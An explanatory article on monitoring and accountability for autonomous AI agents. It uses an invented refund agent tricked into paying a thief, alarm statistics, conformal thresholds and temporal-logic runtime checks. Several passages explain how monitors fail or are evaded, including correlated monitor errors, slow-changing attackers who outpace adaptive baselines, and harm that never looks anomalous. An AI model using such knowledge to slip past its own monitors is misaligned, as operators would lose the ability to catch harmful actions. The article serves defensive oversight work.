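# Monitoring and accountability for autonomous AI agents in real use

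## Agents, operators and the record of a run

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot can answer a question about a late parcel, but an agent can also look the parcel up, order a replacement and write to the customer. Companies now let agents send messages, change records, run code and spend money, often without anyone checking each step. Monitoring an agent means examining its behaviour, during or after the work, so that someone can step in. Accountability means that a person or organisation must explain what the agent did and answer for it.

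*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to reach them. An image classifier ranks low on this scale, and the paper does not count a language model on its own as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, set a firmer cut-off. Among other criteria, a product had to be able to take at least three actions in a row without step-by-step instructions. Thirteen of the 30 are platforms on which businesses set up their own agents, some of which start work whenever an email arrives or a database entry changes and run with no human involved.

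The developer of such an agent trains the model or builds the agent product. The operator is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its task, tools and permissions. The user gives it instructions. One company can be both developer and operator, and sources use these terms differently. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, calls the organisation using an AI system the "deployer" and uses "operator" for everyone from the manufacturer to the importer. Chan and colleagues also write "deployer", but mostly to mean companies such as OpenAI, which run models and agents as a service for others.

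### A refund agent and its trace

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, issues the refund and notifies the customer. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from instruction to stop, and this agent performs 10,000 runs a day. A tool call is a request the agent makes to an outside function during a run. The trace is the ordered record of a run's inputs, tool calls, results and, where available, reasoning text, which the model writes while working out what to do.

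Here is the trace of one invented run.

| Line | Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42:03 | Request arrives from a signed-in customer | Kettle from order 58213 does not heat; customer wants the money back |
| 2 | 10:42:05 | Tool call: `look_up_order(58213)` | Success. Kettle, €49, delivered 9 days ago, paid with card 4417, the only card on the account |
| 3 | 10:42:07 | Tool call: `check_policy("faulty item")` | Success. Refund within 30 days of delivery, to the card that paid; no return needed under €200 |
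| 4 | 10:42:09 | Reasoning text | Nine days is within the limit; refund €49 to card 4417 |
| 5 | 10:42:11 | Tool call: `issue_refund(58213, €49, card 4417)` | Success. Refund accepted |
| 6 | 10:42:13 | Tool call: `notify_customer(58213)` | Success. Email sent; run ends |

Real policies tend to be stricter. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test environment for customer-service agents, requires the agent to verify the customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already given a user number. The agent must list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before changing a record. It may help only one customer per conversation, and it hands over to a human only when the request is beyond what it can do.

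### A harmful run in which nothing fails

Twenty minutes later a second request comes in, for a pair of headphones at €180. The order lookup succeeds and shows that the headphones were delivered 12 days ago and paid for with card 2286, and that another card, 9032, was added to the account that morning. The policy lookup succeeds and returns the same text as before. The customer has written that the old card is closed and asks for the money on the new one. In its reasoning text, the agent treats this as a sensible request. It calls `issue_refund` with card 9032, the payment system accepts, and the email goes out, completing the run in eleven seconds.

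The person at the keyboard had stolen the account's password. The retailer has paid a thief €180, against a rule that the agent had read a few seconds earlier. (Asking the customer to confirm would not have helped here, since the thief would have said yes.)

Ordinary software monitoring is very unlikely to catch a mistake like the headphone refund. Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends watching four signals above all: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how full the system is. The refund changes none of them. If one run in a thousand went the same way, ten refunds out of 10,000 would cost the retailer €1,800 a day, and its count of failed calls would stay at zero.

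Google's definition of an error covers failed calls and also responses that carry a success code but the wrong content. Google says that only end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole system, can detect wrong content. The retailer could run such tests with made-up customers whose correct outcomes it knows in advance. It would then learn how often the agent errs on cases that somebody thought to write down, but not whether the headphone refund was right.

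### What the operator has to do about it

The retailer needs a baseline, a description of what its agent normally does, to compare new runs against if it is to notice the headphone refund. The baseline's usefulness depends on what it records. The share of refunds that go to a card other than the one used for the purchase would help show that the headphone refund was unusual, while durations and call counts would not.

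Agents make this harder than older software does, because an agent may carry out the same task differently each time. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *LedgerAgent*, ran each of 114 simulated retail tasks four times. A standard agent built on the model Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 57.5 per cent of attempts, but in all four attempts on only 24.6 per cent of tasks. Another language model played the customer and may have phrased things differently each time, so the agent may not account for all of this variation. A real retailer's customers will vary much more.

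A departure from the baseline is an anomaly, but it may be innocent, as when a customer has closed a bank card. Google's engineers advise against alerting a person merely because "something seems a bit weird", with an exception for narrow security checks. Detecting harm is therefore a separate task from describing normal behaviour, and it requires a source of ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of whether a given run was correct or harmful. Test environments are built with this knowledge. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, uses tasks written so that the policy permits exactly one outcome, and it scores a run from the final state of the database and the messages to the customer. The retailer has no predefined correct outcomes to check against. It could ask people to read every trace, but at one minute each that would take 167 hours a day, or 21 people reading for eight hours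 each.

In practice the retailer will rely on monitors, which are programs, models or people that examine an agent's behaviour and can raise an alarm. The most important difference between monitors is whether they act before or after line 5 of the trace. A blocking monitor checks the refund before it reaches the payment system and can stop it. An after-the-fact monitor reads the trace after the money has gone, so it can only shorten the detection delay, the time between the start of harmful behaviour and its recognition by someone able to act. Both kinds miss some harmful runs and flag some harmless ones, and at 10,000 runs a day even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work.

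*LedgerAgent* describes a blocking monitor. The system copies the records the agent has read into a structured table, the ledger, and a small program checks each call that would change data against it. The program allows the call, returns it to the model with the rule it broke, or refuses it. Calls that only read data pass unchecked. The retail rules include checks that the order belongs to the customer whose identity the agent has established, that a return concerns a delivered order, and that a refund uses a payment method found in the records. Taken literally, the last check would allow the headphone refund, because card 9032 was in the record the agent had just read. To block it, the retailer would have to write a stricter rule that refunds must go to the card used for the purchase.

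After someone notices the loss, the retailer still has to find its cause. Google makes the same distinction between "what's broken" and "why". The trace shows that the agent chose the wrong card in its reasoning text, after the policy lookup and before the refund. It does not show whether the fault lies with the model, which gave a customer's plea more weight than a rule; with the policy text, which did not mention closed cards; or with whoever built a refund tool that accepts any card on the account. Finding the step, component or instruction behind a failure is called failure attribution, and the result determines who has to fix what.

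In this case the simplest fix may be to change the tool, because the agent never needed to choose a card. If `issue_refund` had accepted only an order number and an amount, and the payment system had always returned money to the card that paid, the thief's request would have failed, however persuasive the message. An agent's delegated authority is the set of permissions it holds on behalf of a person or organisation. Limiting that authority is the only task on the operator's list that does not depend on someone noticing a problem.

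### Answering for a failure and paying for it

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) builds on a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. The definition is of little use until someone has settled who answers to whom, for what and under which circumstances. The retailer's head of customer service might owe an explanation to the account holder, the finance director or a regulator, and each would want a different one.

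Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a loss, usually by paying. It overlaps with accountability, since a sanction can be an order to pay, but either can exist without the other. The retailer might cover the €180 loss within the hour while nobody there can say why the agent chose that card. A software supplier might know exactly why and owe nothing, because its contract excludes the claim. Cooper and colleagues call this "ownership without liability". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of their paper, described it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are the habits of treating bugs as unavoidable and of blaming the computer, and the problem of "many hands", where so many people contributed to an outcome that responsibility is hard to assign.

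Staufer and colleagues observe that on the business platforms in their index, the finished agent is a joint product of the platform company and its customer. The platform company cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, so neither could explain the headphone refund alone.

### An early proposal: identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues wanted regulators, businesses and the public to have "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assessed three measures that could provide it.

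An agent identifier shows the other parties to an interaction that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. The retailer's customer would learn that software is handling the request. The payment company would learn whose agent ordered the refund, and could turn away requests that carry no identifier. The deployer could attach an "agent card" with details such as the agent's goal, tools, permissions, developers and any previous incidents. A regulator that received a complaint could match the identifier to the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

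Real-time monitoring informs the deployer, or the provider of a tool, while the agent is still acting. It includes monitors that block actions and alarms that go off moments after an action. Chan and colleagues thought it most suitable for breaches of clear rules, such as usage caps, limits on tools or leaks of sensitive data. They also suggested pausing unusually large transactions until the user approves, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. When several agents are running, a monitor could check for problems that no single trace reveals, such as prices that move together because the agents are colluding.

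Activity logs are for later use by investigators tracing a harm to its source, researchers, or a deployer looking for patterns that its monitors missed. The deployer's log shows the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's log shows only the requests that reached that tool. In the example, the payment company's log would include the refund call but not the customer's message about a closed card. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents, unlike human ones, can automatically produce detailed records of their own activity, but it also finds that visibility into AI agents remains limited.

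Adoption has been patchy. The index by Staufer and colleagues covers 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Of these, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published stable technical identifiers that a website could verify, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Ten gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. These figures come from public documents and some correspondence, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so some products may do more than their documentation shows. An operator choosing a product has much the same information as the researchers and would have to ask the developer about undocumented features.

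Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption of their measures, partly because of privacy. If agents take over people's errands, a record of what the agents do is close to a record of what the people do. It is also easier to collect, because everything passes through the deployer, and a government or a deployer could use it for surveillance. They recommended giving each party only the records and detail it needs for its legitimate purpose. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post summarising the paper, Chan suggests that recording that an agent used a tool, without the inputs and outputs, may sometimes be enough. That would protect the retailer's customers, but it would also make the kettle run and the headphone run look identical, because the only telling difference between their tool calls is a card number.

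Chan and colleagues also worried about concentrated power. Some users run agents on rented or private hardware, outside any deployer's view. Cloud companies could extend oversight to these users by asking large customers for proof of monitoring, and banks or websites could refuse agents without approved identifiers. But a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. And if useful services admit only agents from certified deployers, people will have to use those deployers even when the logging is excessive or the agent works badly in their language. Chan and colleagues proposed starting with voluntary standards and with high-risk tools only. They also suggested free, open-source identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites.

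## The statistics of alarms when no one knows the right answer

The retailer knows how many alarms its monitors raised, how its refund counts moved over time and how often two monitors disagreed, but not which of yesterday's 10,000 refund runs were harmful. Statisticians have long studied how much one can infer from such data, mostly in factories, medicine and computer security. Several of their results carry over to AI agents but depend on assumptions that an agent in real use can easily violate.

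### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 5 of the 10,000 daily runs are harmful, and the retailer buys a monitor with a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On an average day the monitor flags 4.5 of the 5 harmful runs. It also flags 1 per cent of the 9,995 harmless ones, which is about 100. So about 4 per cent of the alarms (4.5 in 104.5) are for harmful runs.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a general form:

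P(harmful | alarm) = P(harmful) × P(alarm | harmful) ÷ [P(harmful) × P(alarm | harmful) + P(harmless) × P(alarm | harmless)]

With the retailer's numbers, this is 0.0005 × 0.9 ÷ (0.0005 × 0.9 + 0.9995 × 0.01), or 0.043, so about 4.3 per cent of alarms are true. Catching all five harmful runs would raise that share only to 4.8 per cent. For half the alarms to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.00045 ÷ 0.9995, or about 0.045 per cent. That is one false alarm in roughly 2,200 harmless runs, compared with one in 100 for this monitor.

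The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the thing one is looking for is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagines a site with a couple of dozen users, where each day brings a million log records and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are real. When Axelsson compared these requirements with published test results, every anomaly detector he found had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high.

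He was mainly worried about the person who has to respond. He knew of no experiments with security staff, so he turned to studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. For the retailer's reviewer, 96 per cent of warnings would be false.

That may be too pessimistic for refunds. Reading 104 flagged traces at a minute each takes less than two hours and turns up four or five harmful runs, while reading 104 random traces each day would turn up one about every three weeks. But the reviewer may no longer be paying attention by the hundredth trace.

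A false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts calls or whole runs. The kettle refund involved four tool calls. If a monitor checks each call and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it will wrongly flag nearly 4 per cent of such runs, or almost 400 a day.

The retailer can estimate the false-alarm rate quickly, because nearly every alarm it investigates turns out to be false. The miss rate is much harder to estimate. On average, one harmful run every two days raises no alarm. About 9,900 runs a day raise no alarm, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 of them, which would take 330 hours, to expect to find one that was harmful. The total number of alarms doesn't reveal the miss rate either, because five harmful runs add only four to five alarms to a count that varies by about ten from day to day, and a false-alarm rate of 1.045 per cent instead of 1 per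 cent would have the same effect. Tests with simulated thieves would again cover only the methods that someone had thought of.

### A slow rise in large refunds

Counts become more useful when something changes. Suppose the agent normally issues 20 refunds of more than €150 per 1,000 runs, and a new trick spreads among dishonest customers and raises this to 26. The retailer checks the count after each batch of 1,000 runs, ten times a day.

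The simplest alarm is a fixed limit on the count in each batch. If the runs are independent, the normal count has a standard deviation of 4.4, so the customary limit of three standard deviations above the mean is just above 33. If the average count is 26, a batch will exceed that limit only about 7 per cent of the time. The retailer would wait 14 batches on average for an alarm, with a 59 per cent chance of none in the first seven.

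In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test that adds up small excesses instead of waiting for a large one. This cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score S:

S = max(0, previous S + observation − normal mean − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the score drift back towards zero while the process is normal. The floor at zero stops the score from going negative during a long quiet spell, which would hide a later rise. k is often set to half the increase one wants to detect, which here is 3. If h is 20 and the trick starts in batch 4, a day might go as follows.

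| Batch | Large refunds | Count minus 23 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 27 | +4 | 5 |
| 5 | 24 | +1 | 6 |
| 6 | 29 | +6 | 12 |
| 7 | 25 | +2 | 14 |
| 8 | 28 | +5 | 19 |
| 9 | 23 | 0 | 19 |
| 10 | 27 | +4 | 23 (alarm) |

No batch comes near 34. But S grows by an average of 3 per batch once the trick is in use, so it passes 20 after about seven batches, or 17 hours.

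The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two kinds of alarm on standard measurements. A fixed limit needs 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a cumulative-sum test needs about 10. The fixed limit is slightly faster at detecting a sudden jump of three standard deviations, needing 2.0 observations compared with 2.6. Many factories therefore run both, and the retailer could do the same at almost no cost.

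The choice of h is a choice between delay and false alarms. The software company SAS publishes tables of average waiting times. These are its figures for a test that looks only for increases, with k at half a standard deviation:

| h, in standard deviations | Observations between false alarms | Observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
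| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

Each step up in h delays detection by two more observations and makes false alarms almost three times rarer, which is worthwhile when delay does little harm. In the refund example, k is 0.68 standard deviations and h is 4.5, which gives very roughly one false alarm in 1,000 to 2,000 batches, or one every three to seven months. Lowering h from 20 to 10 in the refund table would move the alarm from batch 10 to batch 6, but there would then be a false alarm every week or two.

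The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that no test with the same frequency of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than Page's test. The mathematician Gary Lorden proposed this measure of delay. The proof of this result assumes that one knows how the observations behave before and after the change.

This is nearly true for a count of refunds, but *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that it is not true for the text an agent writes. The paper's alternative works like a gambler who starts with €1 and repeatedly bets that the agent's behaviour has changed, at odds that are fair if it has not. If nothing has changed, the gambler's chance of ever reaching €1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, so a large fortune is good evidence of a change. The gambler can learn what to bet on while betting.

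Even with simple counts, the retailer has to estimate the normal mean. If it uses the first two days, its estimate of 20 has a standard error of about 1. If the true mean is 21, false alarms will come roughly five times as often. Refunds also arrive in clumps, for instance after a faulty product goes on sale, which makes the counts vary more than they would if runs were independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this kind of dependence is normal for a deployed language model, because prompts, users and tools all respond to what came before.

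There may be no normal period to measure. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that quality in long dialogues declined from the first turn. The researchers then removed this early decline, leaving only a drift they had scheduled. They tuned a cumulative-sum rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. Within 33 turns, the rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on one model and 1 of 18 on the other.

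The retailer has a similar problem. If thieves have been taking five refunds a day since the agent went live, those refunds are part of the normal 20 per 1,000, and Page's test will never raise an alarm about them.

### Grading monitors by how often they agree

Suppose the retailer now has three monitors, A, B and C, which each mark every run as harmful or harmless, and nobody knows the right answers. The retailer can still work out how accurate each monitor is if the monitors err independently of one another and each is equally accurate on harmful and harmless runs.

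Score a monitor +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average score is then 2 × accuracy − 1. Two monitors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is when the product of their scores is +1, so the average product is 2 × agreement − 1. If their errors are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × accuracy of one − 1) × (2 × accuracy of the other − 1)

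Say that A and B agree on 86 per cent of runs, A and C on 77 per cent, and B and C on 74 per cent. The left-hand sides are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's term: 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81. A's term is therefore 0.9 and its accuracy 95 per cent. The same steps give 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, or accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent. (Accuracies of 5, 10 and 20 per cent would produce exactly the same agreements, so the retailer also has to assume that its monitors are better than a coin toss.)

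In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method, which allows each observer a different error rate for each kind of case. It alternates between estimating the true answers from the observers' error rates and estimating the error rates from those answers. The basic version still needs the errors to be independent once the true answer is fixed, and AI monitors are weakest on this point. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper about agents that reuse stored reasoning, notes that the errors of language models are correlated. Monitors built on similar models may well be misled by the same customer's story, or by the agent's account of why a refund was reasonable.

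A small change to the example shows how much damage this does. If all three monitors are wrong together on 10 per cent of runs and behave as before on the rest, their real accuracies fall by about ten points, to 85.5, 81 and 72 per cent. But they now agree more often, on 87.4, 79.3 and 76.6 per cent of runs, so the calculation gives estimated accuracies of 95, 91 and 82 per cent, slightly higher than before.

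Monitors of different kinds should share fewer errors. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a language model judge with a statistical monitor of the agent's behaviour. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18 per cent of the cases in which it had taken in corrupted data. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-data cases. This is a good reason to use both, but the formula still doesn't apply, because it assumes independent errors, and errors that coincide less often than chance would predict are not independent.

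The rarity of harm would be a separate problem even if the errors were independent. A monitor that never raises an alarm is correct on 99.95 per cent of the retailer's runs. Three such monitors would always agree, and the calculation would give each a perfect score.

The result is little better with more realistic monitors. If two monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent, and one then stops catching harmful runs altogether, the number of runs on which they agree falls by about 4 in 10,000. Chance alone moves that number by about 14 from day to day. Almost all runs are harmless, so the method mainly measures accuracy on harmless runs.

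*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) makes weaker claims that do not assume independence. If two judges disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong. B and C in the example above disagree on 26 per cent of runs, so at least one of them must be wrong on 13 per cent or more. If a supplier claimed that both were 90 per cent accurate, the retailer could show that the claim was false without labelling any runs.

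Corrada-Emmanuel's paper extends this reasoning to judges who choose among several grades. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of a benchmark's authors, had compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and marked each pair as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel required each grader to be right on more than half of the pairs that truly belonged under each mark. A program checked every possible combination of true wins and ties and found none in which both graders could meet the requirement. Votes by human experts supported this result. One grader matched the experts on only one of the four pairs where they preferred the first answer, and the other matched them on only one of seven ties.

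The same kind of argument works for rare harms if the requirement concerns alarms rather than overall accuracy. Suppose two monitors each flag 100 runs a day but have only five of these in common. They cannot both meet a requirement that at least half of a monitor's alarms be true and that it catch at least 60 per cent of harmful runs. If at least half of each monitor's alarms were true, there would be at least 50 harmful runs. But if each caught at least 60 per cent of harmful runs, at least 20 per cent would be caught by both, and with only five shared alarms there could be no more than 25 harmful runs. This is a useful check on vendors' claims, but it cannot identify which monitor is at fault. If the two monitors flag the same 100 runs, the check cannot show whether either meets the requirement, since they may be making the same mistakes.

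### Thresholds taken from past runs

Many monitors, including trained detectors that learn an agent's usual behaviour, produce a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. Conformal methods set this threshold using past data, with a mathematical limit on false alarms.

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the basic procedure. The operator collects n runs that it knows to be normal, and that it did not use to train the detector, and scores them. A new run then gets a p-value:

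p = (1 + number of reference runs that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when p is at or below the false-alarm rate the operator accepts. If the new run is harmless and comes from the same source as the reference runs, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm cannot exceed the chosen rate. This limit holds for any detector, even one that catches almost no harmful runs.

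The retailer needs at least 2,222 reference runs to set the limit at 0.045 per cent, where half its alarms could be true. With fewer, the lowest possible p-value is above the limit and the monitor can never go off. Reading 2,222 traces takes 37 hours, which is manageable, but the reader has to be good at spotting harmful runs, because a random selection of that size will contain one on average. If the reader misses it and it has the highest score in the set, the monitor will only flag runs that look at least as strange.

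The limit also holds only on average over the reference sets the retailer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an operator with an "unlucky" set can have too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. With 2,222 runs and the threshold at the highest score among them, the true rate will exceed 0.045 per cent in 37 per cent of cases, and will be more than double that in about one case in seven. Bates and colleagues constructed stricter p-values that hold for, say, 95 per cent of operators but detect fewer outliers. The retailer could get a similar assurance by reading about 6,700 normal runs instead of 2,222.

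Limiting false alarms per run still does not limit the share of alarms that are false. To limit that share, Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses a whole day's p-values together. It sorts the m values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the value is no greater than k ÷ m times the acceptable share of false alarms, and flags every run up to that position. If the retailer accepts that half of all alarms may be false, flagging just its five harmful runs would require each to have a p-value of 0.00025 or less, which takes about 4,000 reference runs. The procedure needs the full day's results, so it suits an after-the-fact monitor. Other versions decide run by run, but they are more cautious about flagging runs.

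An alarm can go off at any step of an agent's run, so longer runs have more chances of a false alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, deals with this by calibrating on whole successful runs, which makes the limit on the false alarm rate apply to the whole run rather than to each step.

Conformal methods can also limit misses, but they then need a reference set of harmful examples. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) studies monitors that block an agent's actions and finds that, with n such examples, a monitor can guarantee a miss rate below about 1 ÷ (n + 1) only by blocking everything. To guarantee that it misses at most 1 per cent of fraudulent refunds, the retailer would need about 99 confirmed frauds. Five occur each day, but the retailer would still have to find them, which is the problem the monitor is meant to solve.

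All of these limits hold only if new runs resemble the old ones closely enough to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information. A new model, a revised refund policy or a seasonal change, such as the week after Christmas, can violate this condition. In one of Dubey's tests, a monitor calibrated on healthy runs of one language model flagged 75 per cent of healthy runs when another model did the same tasks, and was no better than chance at telling healthy runs from failed ones. It worked well again after being recalibrated on the new model.

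One remedy is to let the threshold adapt. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this for forecasts of agents' evaluation scores, widening the next forecast ranges whenever a score fell outside the current one. After a new release of the coding agent Windsurf, the ranges widened by 35 per cent within six hours and settled again over two days, while scores fell outside fixed ranges more often.

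But that method learns from each score as it comes in, and the retailer rarely finds out whether a refund was right. The retailer could instead adjust the threshold to keep the number of alarms steady, but then a wave of fraud would raise the threshold. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same dilemma in simulations. A fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, while a moving one can adjust to an attacker who changes slowly enough.

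Xie suggests designing the threshold and the change test together. When a cumulative-sum test detects a shift in the agent's behaviour, the operator should stop using the old threshold and build a new one. The retailer would need another 37 hours of reading after every significant change, which would give it a strong incentive to change the agent less often.

### Anomalies without harm, and harm without anomalies

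Even with a perfect baseline, an anomaly detector would find only unusual runs. Suppose 100 honest customers and five thieves ask for a refund to a different card each day. A detector that flags every changed card will raise 105 alarms, 100 of them false, and adjusting its threshold will not improve on this. To tell the two groups apart, the retailer has to know whether the account's owner sent the request, which the trace does not record.

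Harm can also occur without changing the usual measurements. Dubey describes a run in which the agent made up a figure while its cumulative anomaly score stayed flat, because inventing a number involves no unusual behaviour. On a public collection of runs labelled safe or unsafe, his monitor caught about half of the cases in which an agent used more authority than it should have, but only 4 per cent of those in which it gave inaccurate information.

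Harm is hardest to detect when it is constant. If the policy text in the retailer's system has said 60 days instead of 30 since the agent went live, then every day the agent pays refunds that it should refuse. The number of refunds is steady, three monitors that read the same text all agree, and the reference runs for the conformal threshold contain the same mistake. When someone corrects the text, the agent's first proper refusals may well set off the alarm.

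## Rules that can be checked while an agent runs

A written rule does not depend on what the agent usually does. If refunds must go back to the card used for the purchase, a program can flag the headphone refund the first time it happens, and can keep flagging such refunds even if thieves have been collecting them since the agent went live. Runtime verification means writing such rules in a formal language and having a program check each new event in a run against them. Engineers used it for safety-critical machines and business processes before anyone applied it to AI agents.

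### One rule and two traces

Suppose the agent may not refund more than €200 unless a supervisor has given approval earlier in the same run. Temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli applied to computer programs in 1977, can express this exactly. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including □ for "always", ◇ for "now or later" and ◆ for "now or earlier". The rule becomes:

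□ (refund over €200 → ◆ approval)

In words: at every point in the run, if the agent issues a refund of more than €200, an approval has already happened.

A program can check this without rereading the run at every step, because it only has to record which of three states the run is in. The run starts in "no approval". From there, an approval moves it to "approved", and a refund over €200 moves it to "violation". Both of these states are permanent, and no other event changes the state. Here are two invented runs about a €450 television.

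| Step | Lawful run | State | Unlawful run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order | No approval | Look up order | No approval |
| 2 | Check policy | No approval | Check policy | No approval |
| 3 | Supervisor approves | Approved | Refund €450 | Violation |
| 4 | Refund €450 | Approved | Notify customer | Violation |
| 5 | Notify customer | Approved | | |

A blocking monitor works out the next state before the call goes through and refuses the call if that state is "violation". The second run would then stay in "no approval" after step 3, and the agent could still ask a supervisor.

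Under this rule, one approval covers everything that follows. After a supervisor approves €450 for the television, the agent could refund €900 for a sofa in the same run. To prevent this, the retailer has to tie each approval to an order and an amount, and the program has to keep a separate state for each order. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer temporal logic that can express "for every order" and set time limits. In one of the paper's invented logs, exporting data 12 hours after the user's consent is lawful, but exporting it after 48 hours is a violation.

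### Rules that need a deadline

A violation of the approval rule happens at a definite moment, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. Rules with this feature are called safety properties. *VIGIL* (2026), a system for checking agents against their written instructions, treats many common requirements as safety properties, such as allowing an action only after a particular check.

No finite trace can show that an agent has broken or kept the rule "every complaint is eventually answered", written □ (complaint → ◇ answer). A complaint that has gone unanswered for a year could still be answered tomorrow, and even if every complaint so far has been answered, another may arrive. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use monitors with three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and neither yet. For the complaints rule, the verdict would always be "neither yet".

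Conversely, an agent can fulfil some rules at a definite moment but cannot visibly break them, such as "The customer eventually gets an email." The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) show that monitors can handle both kinds of rule and some mixtures of the two, but not everything that temporal logic can express.

A deadline solves the problem by turning the rule into a safety property. If the retailer promises an answer within 24 hours, a violation occurs when the 24 hours run out without one. Wang and Wei (2025) describe a suitable state machine in *ProbGuard*. It stays idle until something triggers the duty, then counts down. The required response returns it to idle, but if the count runs out first, it moves permanently to "violation". They apply it to traffic laws, for instance giving a self-driving car ten seconds to move off once the light is green and the way is clear.

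The retailer would need a separate countdown for each complaint, since otherwise an answer to one customer would cancel the countdowns for all the others. It would also need a timer to trigger checks, because when a complaint goes unanswered, there may be no new event to trigger one.

A rule can also make the end of a run the deadline for a required action. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested agents under a rule that they must read a file back after writing it. A monitor that only checks each call as it comes cannot enforce this rule, so their system checks for unfinished duties when the task ends.

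### What AgentSpec prevented

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a simple language for such rules and tested it on three kinds of agent. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In their example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider.

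| Agent | Rules | Tasks | Result with AgentSpec | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing | 25 | 750 risky | Flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code | 2.8 ms |
| Household robot | 12 | 250 risky, plus safe ones | Completed no hazardous tasks; completed 54.3% of safe ones, down from 58.6% | 1.1 ms |
| Self-driving car | 6 | 8 law-breaking scenarios | Obeyed the law in all 8 | Not given |

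The checks take almost no time compared with the runs, which averaged 25 seconds for the code agent and 10 seconds for the robot.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stops over 90 per cent of unsafe code, but it flagged only 333 of 422 programs, or 79 per cent. The difference seems to come from two categories in which AgentSpec flagged nothing. The researchers inspected the programs in those categories and found that the agent had not written the flaw that the task asked for. Without these categories, AgentSpec flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 per cent. The researchers also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one flag in six was false, even though every task asked for something risky. The proportion would probably be much higher in ordinary work, where risky code is rare.

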